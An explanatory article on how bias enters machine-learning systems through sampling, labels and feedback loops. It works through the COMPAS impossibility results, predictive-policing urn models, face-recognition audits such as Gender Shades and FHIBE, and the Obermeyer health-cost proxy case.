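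### A project as a chain of functions

Suresh and Guttag describe a machine-learning project as a chain of functions. X is the facts about people that developers would ideally know, and Y is the outcome they care about, such as creditworthiness. A sampling function, s, selects the people in the dataset from the population. Two measurement functions, r and t, turn X into the recorded features X′ and Y into the recorded label Y′. The developers would like a function from X to Y, but training can only give them f, which predicts Y′ from X′. An evaluation function, k, computes how well f performs on test data. A function h then turns the model's output, together with anything else the decision-maker knows, into a decision.

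| Function | Bias that enters there | Remedy that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| s (sampling) | Representation | Collect more records from the missing group |
| r and t (measurement) | Measurement | Choose better proxies, or label the records again |
| f (learned function) | Aggregation, learning | Let the model treat groups differently, or change the training objective |
| k (evaluation) | Evaluation | Report errors for each group, on a more representative test set |
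| h (human decision) | Deployment | Show users how uncertain a prediction is, or use a model they can interpret |

Historical bias has no row because it is present in X and Y themselves before anyone samples or measures them. Suresh and Guttag suggest a team could counter it by deliberately sampling in proportions that differ from the real ones, such as by collecting equal numbers of pictures of male and female chief executives.

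Applying a remedy to one function means assuming that the others are acceptable. A team that collects more records, for example, assumes that its labels are acceptable, because the same function, t, will produce the new ones. Some remedies conflict with each other. A method that makes predictions independent of group membership is unlikely to help with aggregation bias, where the model needs to treat groups differently. Other remedies can reduce bias from more than one source. A more balanced sample also makes it less likely that optimizing the training objective will neglect a small group.

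### When more records help

Simple arithmetic shows why extra records fixed Suresh and Guttag's heart-attack model but not their hiring model. Suppose that half the candidates in each of two groups, A and B, are qualified. Raters recognise every qualified candidate in A but only a random 60% of those in B. The records will then show 30% of group B as qualified (60% of 50%).

The table gives the range in which an estimate of B's qualified share would fall about 95% of the time.

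| Records from group B | If every label is correct | If raters recognise 60% of the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 10% to 50% |
| 2,000 | 48% to 52% | 28% to 32% |

When the labels are correct, as they were for the heart-attack researcher, the only problem is the small sample, and more records fix it. More records don't fix the prejudiced ratings, because they make the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong number. An estimate from twenty records might be close to the truth by luck, but one from two thousand almost certainly won't be. Moving the estimate to 50% requires better labels.

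Collecting more records corrects undersampling only if the missing people resemble those already in the data. Suppose half of group B is qualified and the raters make no errors, but 40% of B's qualified members never apply because the company has a bad reputation among them. The records then contain three qualified people for every five unqualified ones, so the qualified share is 37.5%, and collecting more records the same way will converge on that figure. To correct it, the company would have to reach the qualified people who aren't applying.

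### Different causes behind the same data

A developer who sees that 30% of group B have a positive label cannot tell from the records whether raters overlooked qualified people or only 30% were qualified. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem for medical images. Nobody directly observes a patient's disease, but it leaves signs in a scan, and the scan gets a diagnostic label. The scan also contains traces of the patient's group, such as age or the hospital's equipment. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if those traces do not help predict the label once the signs of disease are known. A link between group and disease, group and signs, or group and label can make a dataset biased.

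In a prevalence disparity, a condition is more common in one group's data than in another's. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use it. But if patients of one race have poor access to dermatologists, a clinic's records may give a misleading rate of skin cancer for them. Collecting more data, rebalancing it or training the model to ignore race may then help.

In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs, and a model should learn this. If clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, their scans will also look different, but only because of the referral policy. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for this except better data.

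In an annotation disparity, labels for different groups follow different standards. For example, a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to use as labels might make more mistakes in Spanish than in English. The best remedy is usually to relabel all the data by one consistent standard. Ordinary testing does little to reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

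Jones and colleagues test whether a model should use a link by imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the link would still exist there. A developer cannot determine this from the records alone, because for any dataset there are opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. Every method for reducing bias therefore assumes one of these accounts, whether or not the developer says so. In the hiring example, the company needs outside information to choose between accounts, such as a second panel's ratings of the same candidates.

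Fair representation learning, a popular technique, trains a model to discard information about group membership. Developers hope to remove information the model would otherwise have used, without making it perform worse. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove that the technique cannot do both when the test data resembles the training data. With unlimited data, an ordinarily trained model uses group information only if it helps predict the training labels, and that information will help just as much on the test data. The technique can be worthwhile only if the developer expects the bias in the training data to be absent where the model is used.

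Jones and Glocker also explain why bad labels sometimes do less harm than expected. If the model can recognise from the scan that a patient belongs to the group with bad labels, it can learn a separate rule for that group that reproduces the labelling mistakes. Otherwise it has to use one rule for everyone, and the other patients' correct labels reduce the effect of the mistakes. Their experiments with deliberately corrupted labels fit this explanation.

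### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

A developer who cannot obtain better labels may add a fairness constraint, a condition that the model must meet while training minimises its errors. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that such a constraint can improve accuracy when the training data is biased, although most people expect it to reduce accuracy. It can help because the model with the fewest errors on biased records may not be the most accurate on unbiased ones.

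In the hiring example, suppose that half the candidates in each group have a strong CV, and that 80% of people with strong CVs are qualified, against 20% of people with weak ones. Half of each group is then qualified, as before, and the most accurate rule is to accept candidates with strong CVs. Raters again recognise 60% of the qualified people in group B, so only 48% of the group's candidates with strong CVs have a positive label. A model trained only to minimise errors on these records will reject everyone in group B, because even candidates with strong CVs are more likely than not to have a negative label.

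Now suppose the developer requires equal opportunity, which means the model must accept the same share of the people labelled qualified in each group. Accepting strong CVs meets this condition because the raters overlooked qualified people in B at random, so 80% of those they did recognise have strong CVs, just as in A. Rejecting all of B would now mean rejecting all of A as well. If A supplies three-quarters of the records, rejecting everyone would give an error rate of 45% against the labels, compared with 23% for accepting strong CVs. Training therefore produces the right rule, although many of B's labels are still wrong.

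Equalised odds, a stricter constraint, does worse because it also requires equal false positive rates. This rules out the correct answer, which is to accept strong CVs. On these records, doing so has a false positive rate of 20% in A and 37% in B, because accepting qualified people whom raters overlooked counts as a mistake.

Blum and Stangl compare three remedies. Reweighting means giving B's positive records more weight until the share of positives matches A's.

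| Remedy | Qualified people missing from B's data | Qualified people in B mislabelled | Both problems, with unqualified people possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model |
| Equalised odds | Recovers the best model | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best model | Recovers the best model | Fails |

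The two constraints succeed only if the best rule is not too error-prone and group A is large enough. Requiring equal selection rates, known as demographic or statistical parity, fails even in the first column. If half of group B's qualified people are missing, a correct model that selects half of A should select only a third of those who remain in B.

Reweighting fails in the last column because two distortions can cancel each other out. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in B are qualified, the same proportion as in A. The dataset omits two-thirds of the unqualified people, leaving 300, and raters mislabel half of the qualified people as unqualified. Of the 600 people in the records, 150 have positive labels, again a quarter. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half the qualified people have the wrong label. Something similar may happen in practice. Sariola and colleagues resampled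 hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates, and the groups then appeared equal on the usual measures. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants.

Blum and Stangl's encouraging result assumes that the groups truly have the same base rate, that the best rule is equally accurate in both, and that the bias affects qualified members of B at random. If raters mainly overlooked people from certain colleges, the best rule might no longer satisfy the equal opportunity constraint. When the assumptions hold, B is no more than a quarter of the population, and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, the constraint works however severe the random bias is. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover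 From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

The proof also assumes unlimited data. A neural network trained on a limited dataset can satisfy a constraint on its training records and violate it on new ones, a problem that *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) analyses mathematically. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes another approach, in which developers use a language for expressing probabilities to describe how they think the labels or measurements went wrong, and include that description in training. This improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. The method acts on t without relabelling anything, but developers have to know or guess how the labels went wrong.

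### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known theoretical results on bias came out of a dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's system for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with reoffending recorded over the next two years. Black defendants with no recorded reoffence were nearly twice as likely as white defendants with none to have been rated high-risk, while Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white defendants who did to have been rated low-risk.

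Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity. A reply by Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that predictive parity made ProPublica's kind of fairness impossible in this population.

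Her proof needs only counting. Take 300 people, of whom half reoffend, and a tool with a false negative rate of 30%. The tool flags 105 of the 150 reoffenders. If 60% of flagged people are true positives, it must flag 175 people in all, so 70 of them are false positives. That is 46.7% of the 150 people who do not reoffend. In a second group of 300, 30% reoffend. The tool flags 63 of those 90, and 105 people in all, so 42 are false positives. That is 20% of the 210 who do not reoffend. The general formula is

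false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the base rate and v is the share of flagged people who are true positives. If v and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Chouldechova sets out the trade-off. A court could equalise the false positive rates and keep flags equally reliable, but in the example the first group's false negative rate would rise from 30% to 70%. In the Broward data, it would also have to rise to about 70%. Alternatively, the court could accept flags that are more reliable for one group than the other. If both groups had a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, flags would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.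 Chouldechova thinks giving up equal reliability may be preferable in some cases.

### How general the conflict is

Chouldechova's formula concerns yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people who turn out negative have the same average score, x, in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. It also equals p·y + (1 − p)·x, so p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 30%, then 1 − y = x and 0.3(1 − y) = 0.7x. Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

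All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of judges estimating risk would face the same conflict.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) explains how equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. Suppose an employer's model accepts 70% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants in both groups. If half of one group is suitable and 30% of the other, the model selects 45% of the first and 35% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold, even though the error rates are identical. Equalising the selection rates as well would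 require a model that accepts suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, which would make it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the information inside a model. When base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could predict the outcome.

These proofs say when perfect fairness is impossible. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness must remain. They define a weighted sum of two kinds, poor calibration within groups and unequal scores for people with the same outcome, and show that

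total unfairness = mean squared error × group gap.

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The group gap is one group's share of the people with positive outcomes minus its share of the people with negative outcomes. If two groups are the same size and have base rates of 50% and 30%, the first group makes up 62.5% of the positives and 41.7% of the negatives, a gap of 0.21. For a model with a mean squared error of 0.20, the total is about 0.04, and halving the error halves the total.

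A remedy that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore only exchanges one kind of unfairness for another, while better information about applicants can reduce their sum. This is a useful correction to the idea that greater fairness always means lower accuracy. However, it assumes that scores are calibrated over the whole population, and unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in the sum, so the total could be small even when both wrongs are large.

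Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption, shared by all these results, that base rates are fixed. People may comply with a rule more often when the penalty for breaking it is larger. An agency could equalise its error rates by randomly altering some of the model's outputs, then adjust the penalties until both groups break the rule equally often. Equal error rates and equally reliable flags would then be compatible. But two people with the same flag might pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, but do not recommend it in general.

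### Do unequal error rates prove bias?

Defenders of COMPAS can reasonably point out that when base rates differ between groups and flags are equally reliable, error rates will also differ, even if the developers made no mistake and held no prejudice. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that if a disease is harder to see in one group's scans, a gap in performance does not by itself show that the model is biased.

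The argument does not make the consequences fair. Chouldechova considers a court that gives people with a high-risk rating extra time in prison, say two years. With false positive rates of 46.7% and 20%, people who would not have reoffended would serve about six months longer on average in the first group than in the second. Other recorded differences explained only part of the gap in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she accounted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

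A more basic reply is that nobody observes reoffending itself, only arrests and charges. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suresh and Guttag add that police watch minority communities more closely, so arrest records exaggerate differences in crime between communities.

Suppose that the base rates of 50% and 30% in the example reflect only the reoffenders who were caught. Half of each group really reoffends, but the police catch everyone in the first group and only 60% of reoffenders in the second. In the second group, 60 of the 150 reoffenders have escaped notice. If the tool flags 70% of them, the same share as among those who were caught, those 42 people account for all the group's recorded false positives. The true false positive rates would be 46.7% in the first group and zero in the second. Flags would be right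 60% of the time in the first group and always in the second, so the tool would fail Northpointe's test as well as ProPublica's.

This extreme case does not show that COMPAS was biased in this way, but it does show that both sides' calculations relied on the same doubtful label. Unequal error rates are better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness, starting with whether the recorded base rates are accurate. If they are, the court has to choose between kinds of fairness. Otherwise, it needs a better measure of reoffending, which means changing t, and no constraint on f can replace that change.

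### How a feedback loop creates its own evidence

The function h comes last in the chain, but its decisions can determine what s collects next. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. The program PredPol used mathematics from earthquake models, on the theory that a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports the objection that seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes wherever they happen, while police officers mostly record crime where they are.

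*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B.

1. The urn starts with red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to past recorded crime.
2. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for.
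3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

Each colour's share is both the system's estimate of the corresponding area's share of crime and the chance that a patrol goes there. Ensign and colleagues make the generous assumption that officers have no prejudice and discover crime at exactly the area's true rate. They also assume at first that all the data comes from patrols. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

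If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn still won't reliably settle at an even mixture. It settles at a random level that depends partly on the balls it started with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The mixture will stay close to where it began if the urn starts with a thousand balls that reflect years of uneven patrols.

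If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. But the number of black balls added for B depends on both how common crime is there and how often the officer goes there. When half the balls in the urn are black, about 52% of new balls are black, which raises the black share above half. The officer then visits B more often, so an even larger share of the next balls is black. The black share of new balls always exceeds the black share already in the urn, so in the long run every patrol goes to B.

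Residents can report crimes whether or not an officer is there, so their reports weaken the loop. If reports match true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives B about 54% of patrols in this example, close to the correct 52%. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when a prediction would be most useful. Reports remove the loop entirely only if the system ignores what patrols discover.

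The correction discounts crimes found in places that the police visit often. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. For example, if 90% of patrols go to A, the system keeps 10% of the crimes discovered there and 90% of those discovered in B. At equal crime rates, the system then adds balls for both areas equally often (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so the extra patrols in A no longer count as evidence of more crime there. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. A police department could apply the correction to the data it feeds into a commercial program, without access to the program's code.

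Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn, which used only crimes that patrols discovered, moved towards sending every patrol there, while the corrected urn settled near the right share. In a simulation of PredPol itself, the share fluctuated widely without the correction and stayed around the right level with it, though it was still quite noisy. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) shows a similar drift in simulated patrols of Baltimore, which are less evenly spread across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

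The urn model covers only two areas and one kind of crime, and its predictions use only counts. The correction also assumes that discoveries and reports follow true crime rates, which is the most generous of the assumptions. It corrects s by accounting for where the police have looked. If officers ignore drug use in one area but record it in another, or residents of one area are afraid to call the police, the fault is in t, and the corrected urn would still settle on the wrong shares, much as two thousand prejudiced ratings settle on 30%.

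## Audits of training data, labels and benchmarks

Ensign and colleagues assume in their urn model that officers discover crime at its true rate. With a real dataset, researchers have to check such assumptions. The most direct way is a data audit, in which they inspect the records, often before anyone has trained a model on them.

### How a data audit works

The auditor first counts who is in the data and compares the counts with the people the system will serve. The auditor counts combinations of traits as well as single traits, because a set of 100 faces could be half women and half dark-skinned and still contain no dark-skinned women. The auditor then asks what the label measures, who assigned it and by what rule. Finally, the auditor compares the date and place of the records with those of the intended use.

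Even counting the people in each group can be difficult, because many datasets do not record race or skin tone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, has no detailed ethnicity data for its photos. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that ituses country of birth instead, and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. Other auditors use software to guess people's ages or skin types, and the software's mistakes can then look like imbalances in the data. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) tests whether the men and women in a face dataset have the same spread of ages and skin types, and corrects for the software's errors. Some of the tests gave different results without that correction.

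Auditors can find some faults only by talking to the people who collected the data. Arias-Duart and colleagues audited the Spanish research programme on diseases of old age mainly through interviews. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there, and one study took its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer. The healthy volunteers were younger on average than the patients, because healthy old people are hard to recruit. A model trained on these records might therefore learn to recognise old age instead of disease.

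An audit of training data can suggest how a model might treat different groups, but the model has to be tested to find out how it does. Two models trained on the same unbalanced records can show different performance gaps between groups, because the gaps also depend on the training objective and the type of model. A model may also perform well for a scarce group if that group's cases resemble everyone else's.

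### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited two benchmarks and then tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. They labelled one photo of each person in the benchmarks by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose designers had aimed for geographic diversity, and 86.2% of Adience.

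Such skews arise partly because many teams gather pictures with face-detection software. If the software misses some people's faces, those people never enter the benchmark that could have revealed the fault. IJB-A was built without face detectors for this reason, but it still had few dark-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new benchmark from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The table shows who was in each benchmark and how often each product got the gender wrong on the new one.

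| | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of new benchmark | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
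| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

With the same error rates on IJB-A, where dark-skinned women are scarce, IBM's product would have had an overall error of only about 5%.

Differences in photo quality could have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistent and members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The products still did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 23.8% to 36.0%. This is good evidence that photo quality doesn't explain the whole pattern, although the comparison group was small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

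The test could not identify the cause, because none of the companies described its training data. Skin colour alone does not explain the results for Face++, which did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have contained too few examples of certain face shapes or ways women present themselves.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a repeat of the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for darker-skinned women. Naming the companies publicly seems to have led them to improve. It is less clear which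 technical changes reduced the errors. Microsoft, for example, said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and an outsider could not separate the two effects.

An accuracy gap that has nearly closed on one set of photos may be wider on another. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested face software on pictures of cricketers. In every region, each product identified women's gender less accurately than men's. For players from the Global North, the difference was nearly 3 points for Microsoft and nearly 10 for Face++.

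### Face analysis in 2025 and 2026

Some widely available tools still have gaps as large as those of 2018. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsightFace and DeepFace were least accurate on Black women, classifying between 32.5% and 58.5% of them correctly. FairFace, the third, classified at least 95.5% of women of every race in the test correctly. Its developers had built a training set balanced by race, which suggests that targeted data collection helped, but the three tools differ in other ways too. Generated faces are also an odd test, because the "correct" answer is the gender the researchers asked the generator to draw.

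Classifying gender is a different task from recognising a person. Face recognition software either checks whether two photos show the same person (verification), as when someone unlocks a phone, or compares one photo with a gallery of many people (search). According to NIST, the leading recognition algorithms are now very accurate, but their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. The gaps are much larger for false positives, in which the software matches two different people, than for false negatives, in which it fails to match two photos of one person. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

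False match rates in face recognition can differ greatly between demographic groups. Using only well-lit portraits, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, compared with about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

In a search, the chances of a false match add up across the gallery, so even a rate that might seem tolerable, such as 1 in 200, becomes a larger risk. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If an operator searches for a woman who is not in the gallery, the chance of a false match is about 18%. For a man it is 0.8%. Doubling the number of women in the gallery would raise a woman's chance to about 33%. More records of a group can therefore help its members if developers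 use them for training, but harm them if an operator adds them to a gallery.

The number of people from each group in the gallery affects NIST's own results. In one example, a search with one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. But the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, and adjusting for that would reduce the ratio to about 60. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women, so a large gap is avoidable.

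False positives and false negatives also tend to have different causes. NIST attributes uneven false positives to developers who train on data that lacks diversity and do not train their algorithms to equalise the rates. False negatives depend heavily on how the photo is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites poor lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people. Better training data can reduce false positives, as can a stricter threshold set to protect the worst-affected group, though the stricter threshold will also cause more missed matches. Better lighting or an adjustable camera can reduce false negatives.

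Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps and average errors are also falling in the newest age estimation algorithms. One new algorithm had the lowest false negative rate so far for women, 6.0%, and the second-lowest for men, 12.8%, about twice the women's rate.

People can now also ask a general-purpose chatbot to compare faces, and the familiar pattern does not always hold there. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine small open models that accept both images and text. One gave only two different scores and was useless. Five of the other eight made the most errors on white people in the IJB-C benchmark. The test used about 5,000 pairs of white people but only 670 pairs of Africans, so the African figures are less certain. In *Demographic and Linguistic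 Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini compared faces correctly 90.0% of the time on average but only 80.1% for Asian women, its worst group.

Öztürk and colleagues also show that an inaccurate model can look fair. The most accurate model in their study, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of about 5% on IJB-C, while Qwen2-VL-2B had one of about 34%. But Qwen2-VL-2B scored better on one common measure of inequality because its false matches were spread more evenly across groups. An auditor who reported only the gap between groups would recommend a model that performs poorly for all of them.

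### A benchmark built with consent

Most older face benchmarks consist of pictures that researchers took from the web. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who leads AI governance at Sony, says that companies that wanted to check their models for bias therefore often had to use pictures of people who had not properly consented or been paid. To address this, her team created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in late 2025.

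FHIBE contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people around the world (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Contractors recruited the participants and paid them at least their country's minimum wage. Participants described their own ancestry, pronouns, age and skin tone, and the records also cover hairstyle, lighting and camera model. Developers can use these details to find differences in accuracy between groups and look for their causes. In the *Nature* paper that introduced the benchmark, the team reported that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and that greater variety in their hairstyles was one reason.

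The project also shows that it is hard to balance a dataset deliberately. Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the resulting dataset had too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin.

Collecting the images for FHIBE cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 an image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 an image for collection alone, a training set of a million images would cost $30 million. Paid, consensual collection is therefore much easier to afford for a test set than for a large model's training set. Sony's terms also forbid developers to train ordinary models on FHIBE.

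Protecting people's privacy also limited whom the benchmark could include. Sony left out children because publishing their pictures raised difficult questions about their rights. It also excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, four states that are home to about a quarter of the US population. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data. Participants also had to pass an English test. Sony published information on disability and pregnancy only as totals, which protects participants but prevents outside auditors from using it to check whether a model works for disabled people.

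Consent is hard to keep meaningful after a dataset is published. If a participant withdraws, Sony issues a new version and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it, but withdrawal does not affect products that companies have already developed with the data. Participants also had to accept a small risk that strangers would identify them or use their pictures for deepfakes.

Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet is an example of another remedy, dataset documentation. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, so that whoever releases a dataset answers a standard list of questions about who made it, who is in it and what it is suitable for. A company testing software for care homes could learn from the datasheet that FHIBE has few older people, and choose another dataset. Documentation only helps if people read it, though, and it leaves the data unchanged. It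 also depends on what its writers could check, and Hutiri and Hoag say they had to take participants' ages at face value.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A dataset can include the right people and still have the wrong label. In the best-known example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs needed the most help.

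The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They could therefore compare the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were, which its developers had not designed it to predict. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results also showed more severe illness in Black patients at the same score, including worse diabetes and high blood pressure, so the difference was not just due to doctors diagnosing Black patients more readily.

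The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with its cost label would have found little wrong. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty and other barriers kept some Black patients from getting care, and that they may have had less trust in the health system or received different treatment from doctors.

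The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real system would have to predict, so the researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share, but it remained well below the share in the simulation.

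The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and the new label reduced this gap by 84%. Few remedies for bias have such strong evidence. Extra cost data could not have done the same, for the same reason that extra ratings did not help the hiring model. However, the remedy required health records for every patient, and many organisations rely on a proxy because they never recorded what they wanted to know.

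Arias-Duart and colleagues recommend that no professional should label clinical data by hand alone. Extra reviewers can offset one doctor's habits, but they can't correct a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

### When the records are old

American doctors have used the 2013 pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Statisticians fitted the equations to past health records, just as developers train a machine-learning model. Some of the records came from a study that began in 1948. Since then, smoking has declined and treatment has improved.

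In *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018), Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues compared the pooled cohort equations with newer data. The equations overestimated risk by about 20% on average, and the errors were especially marked for Black adults. For about 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible, the estimate was less than 70% or more than 250% of the estimate for a white person with otherwise identical risk factors. The team's updated equations were more accurate for both races and sexes, and moved about 11.8 million Americans out of the high-risk category.

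Besides relying on old data, the original equations drew on only about 4,300 Black people out of 24,600, which made the estimates for Black adults less stable. Yadlowsky and colleagues replaced the oldest records and also changed the statistical method, so their overall result does not show how much of the improvement came from newer data. The case is still a useful warning because the equations influenced who took drugs to prevent heart disease, and a wrong estimate could lead to unnecessary treatment or to no treatment for someone who needed it.

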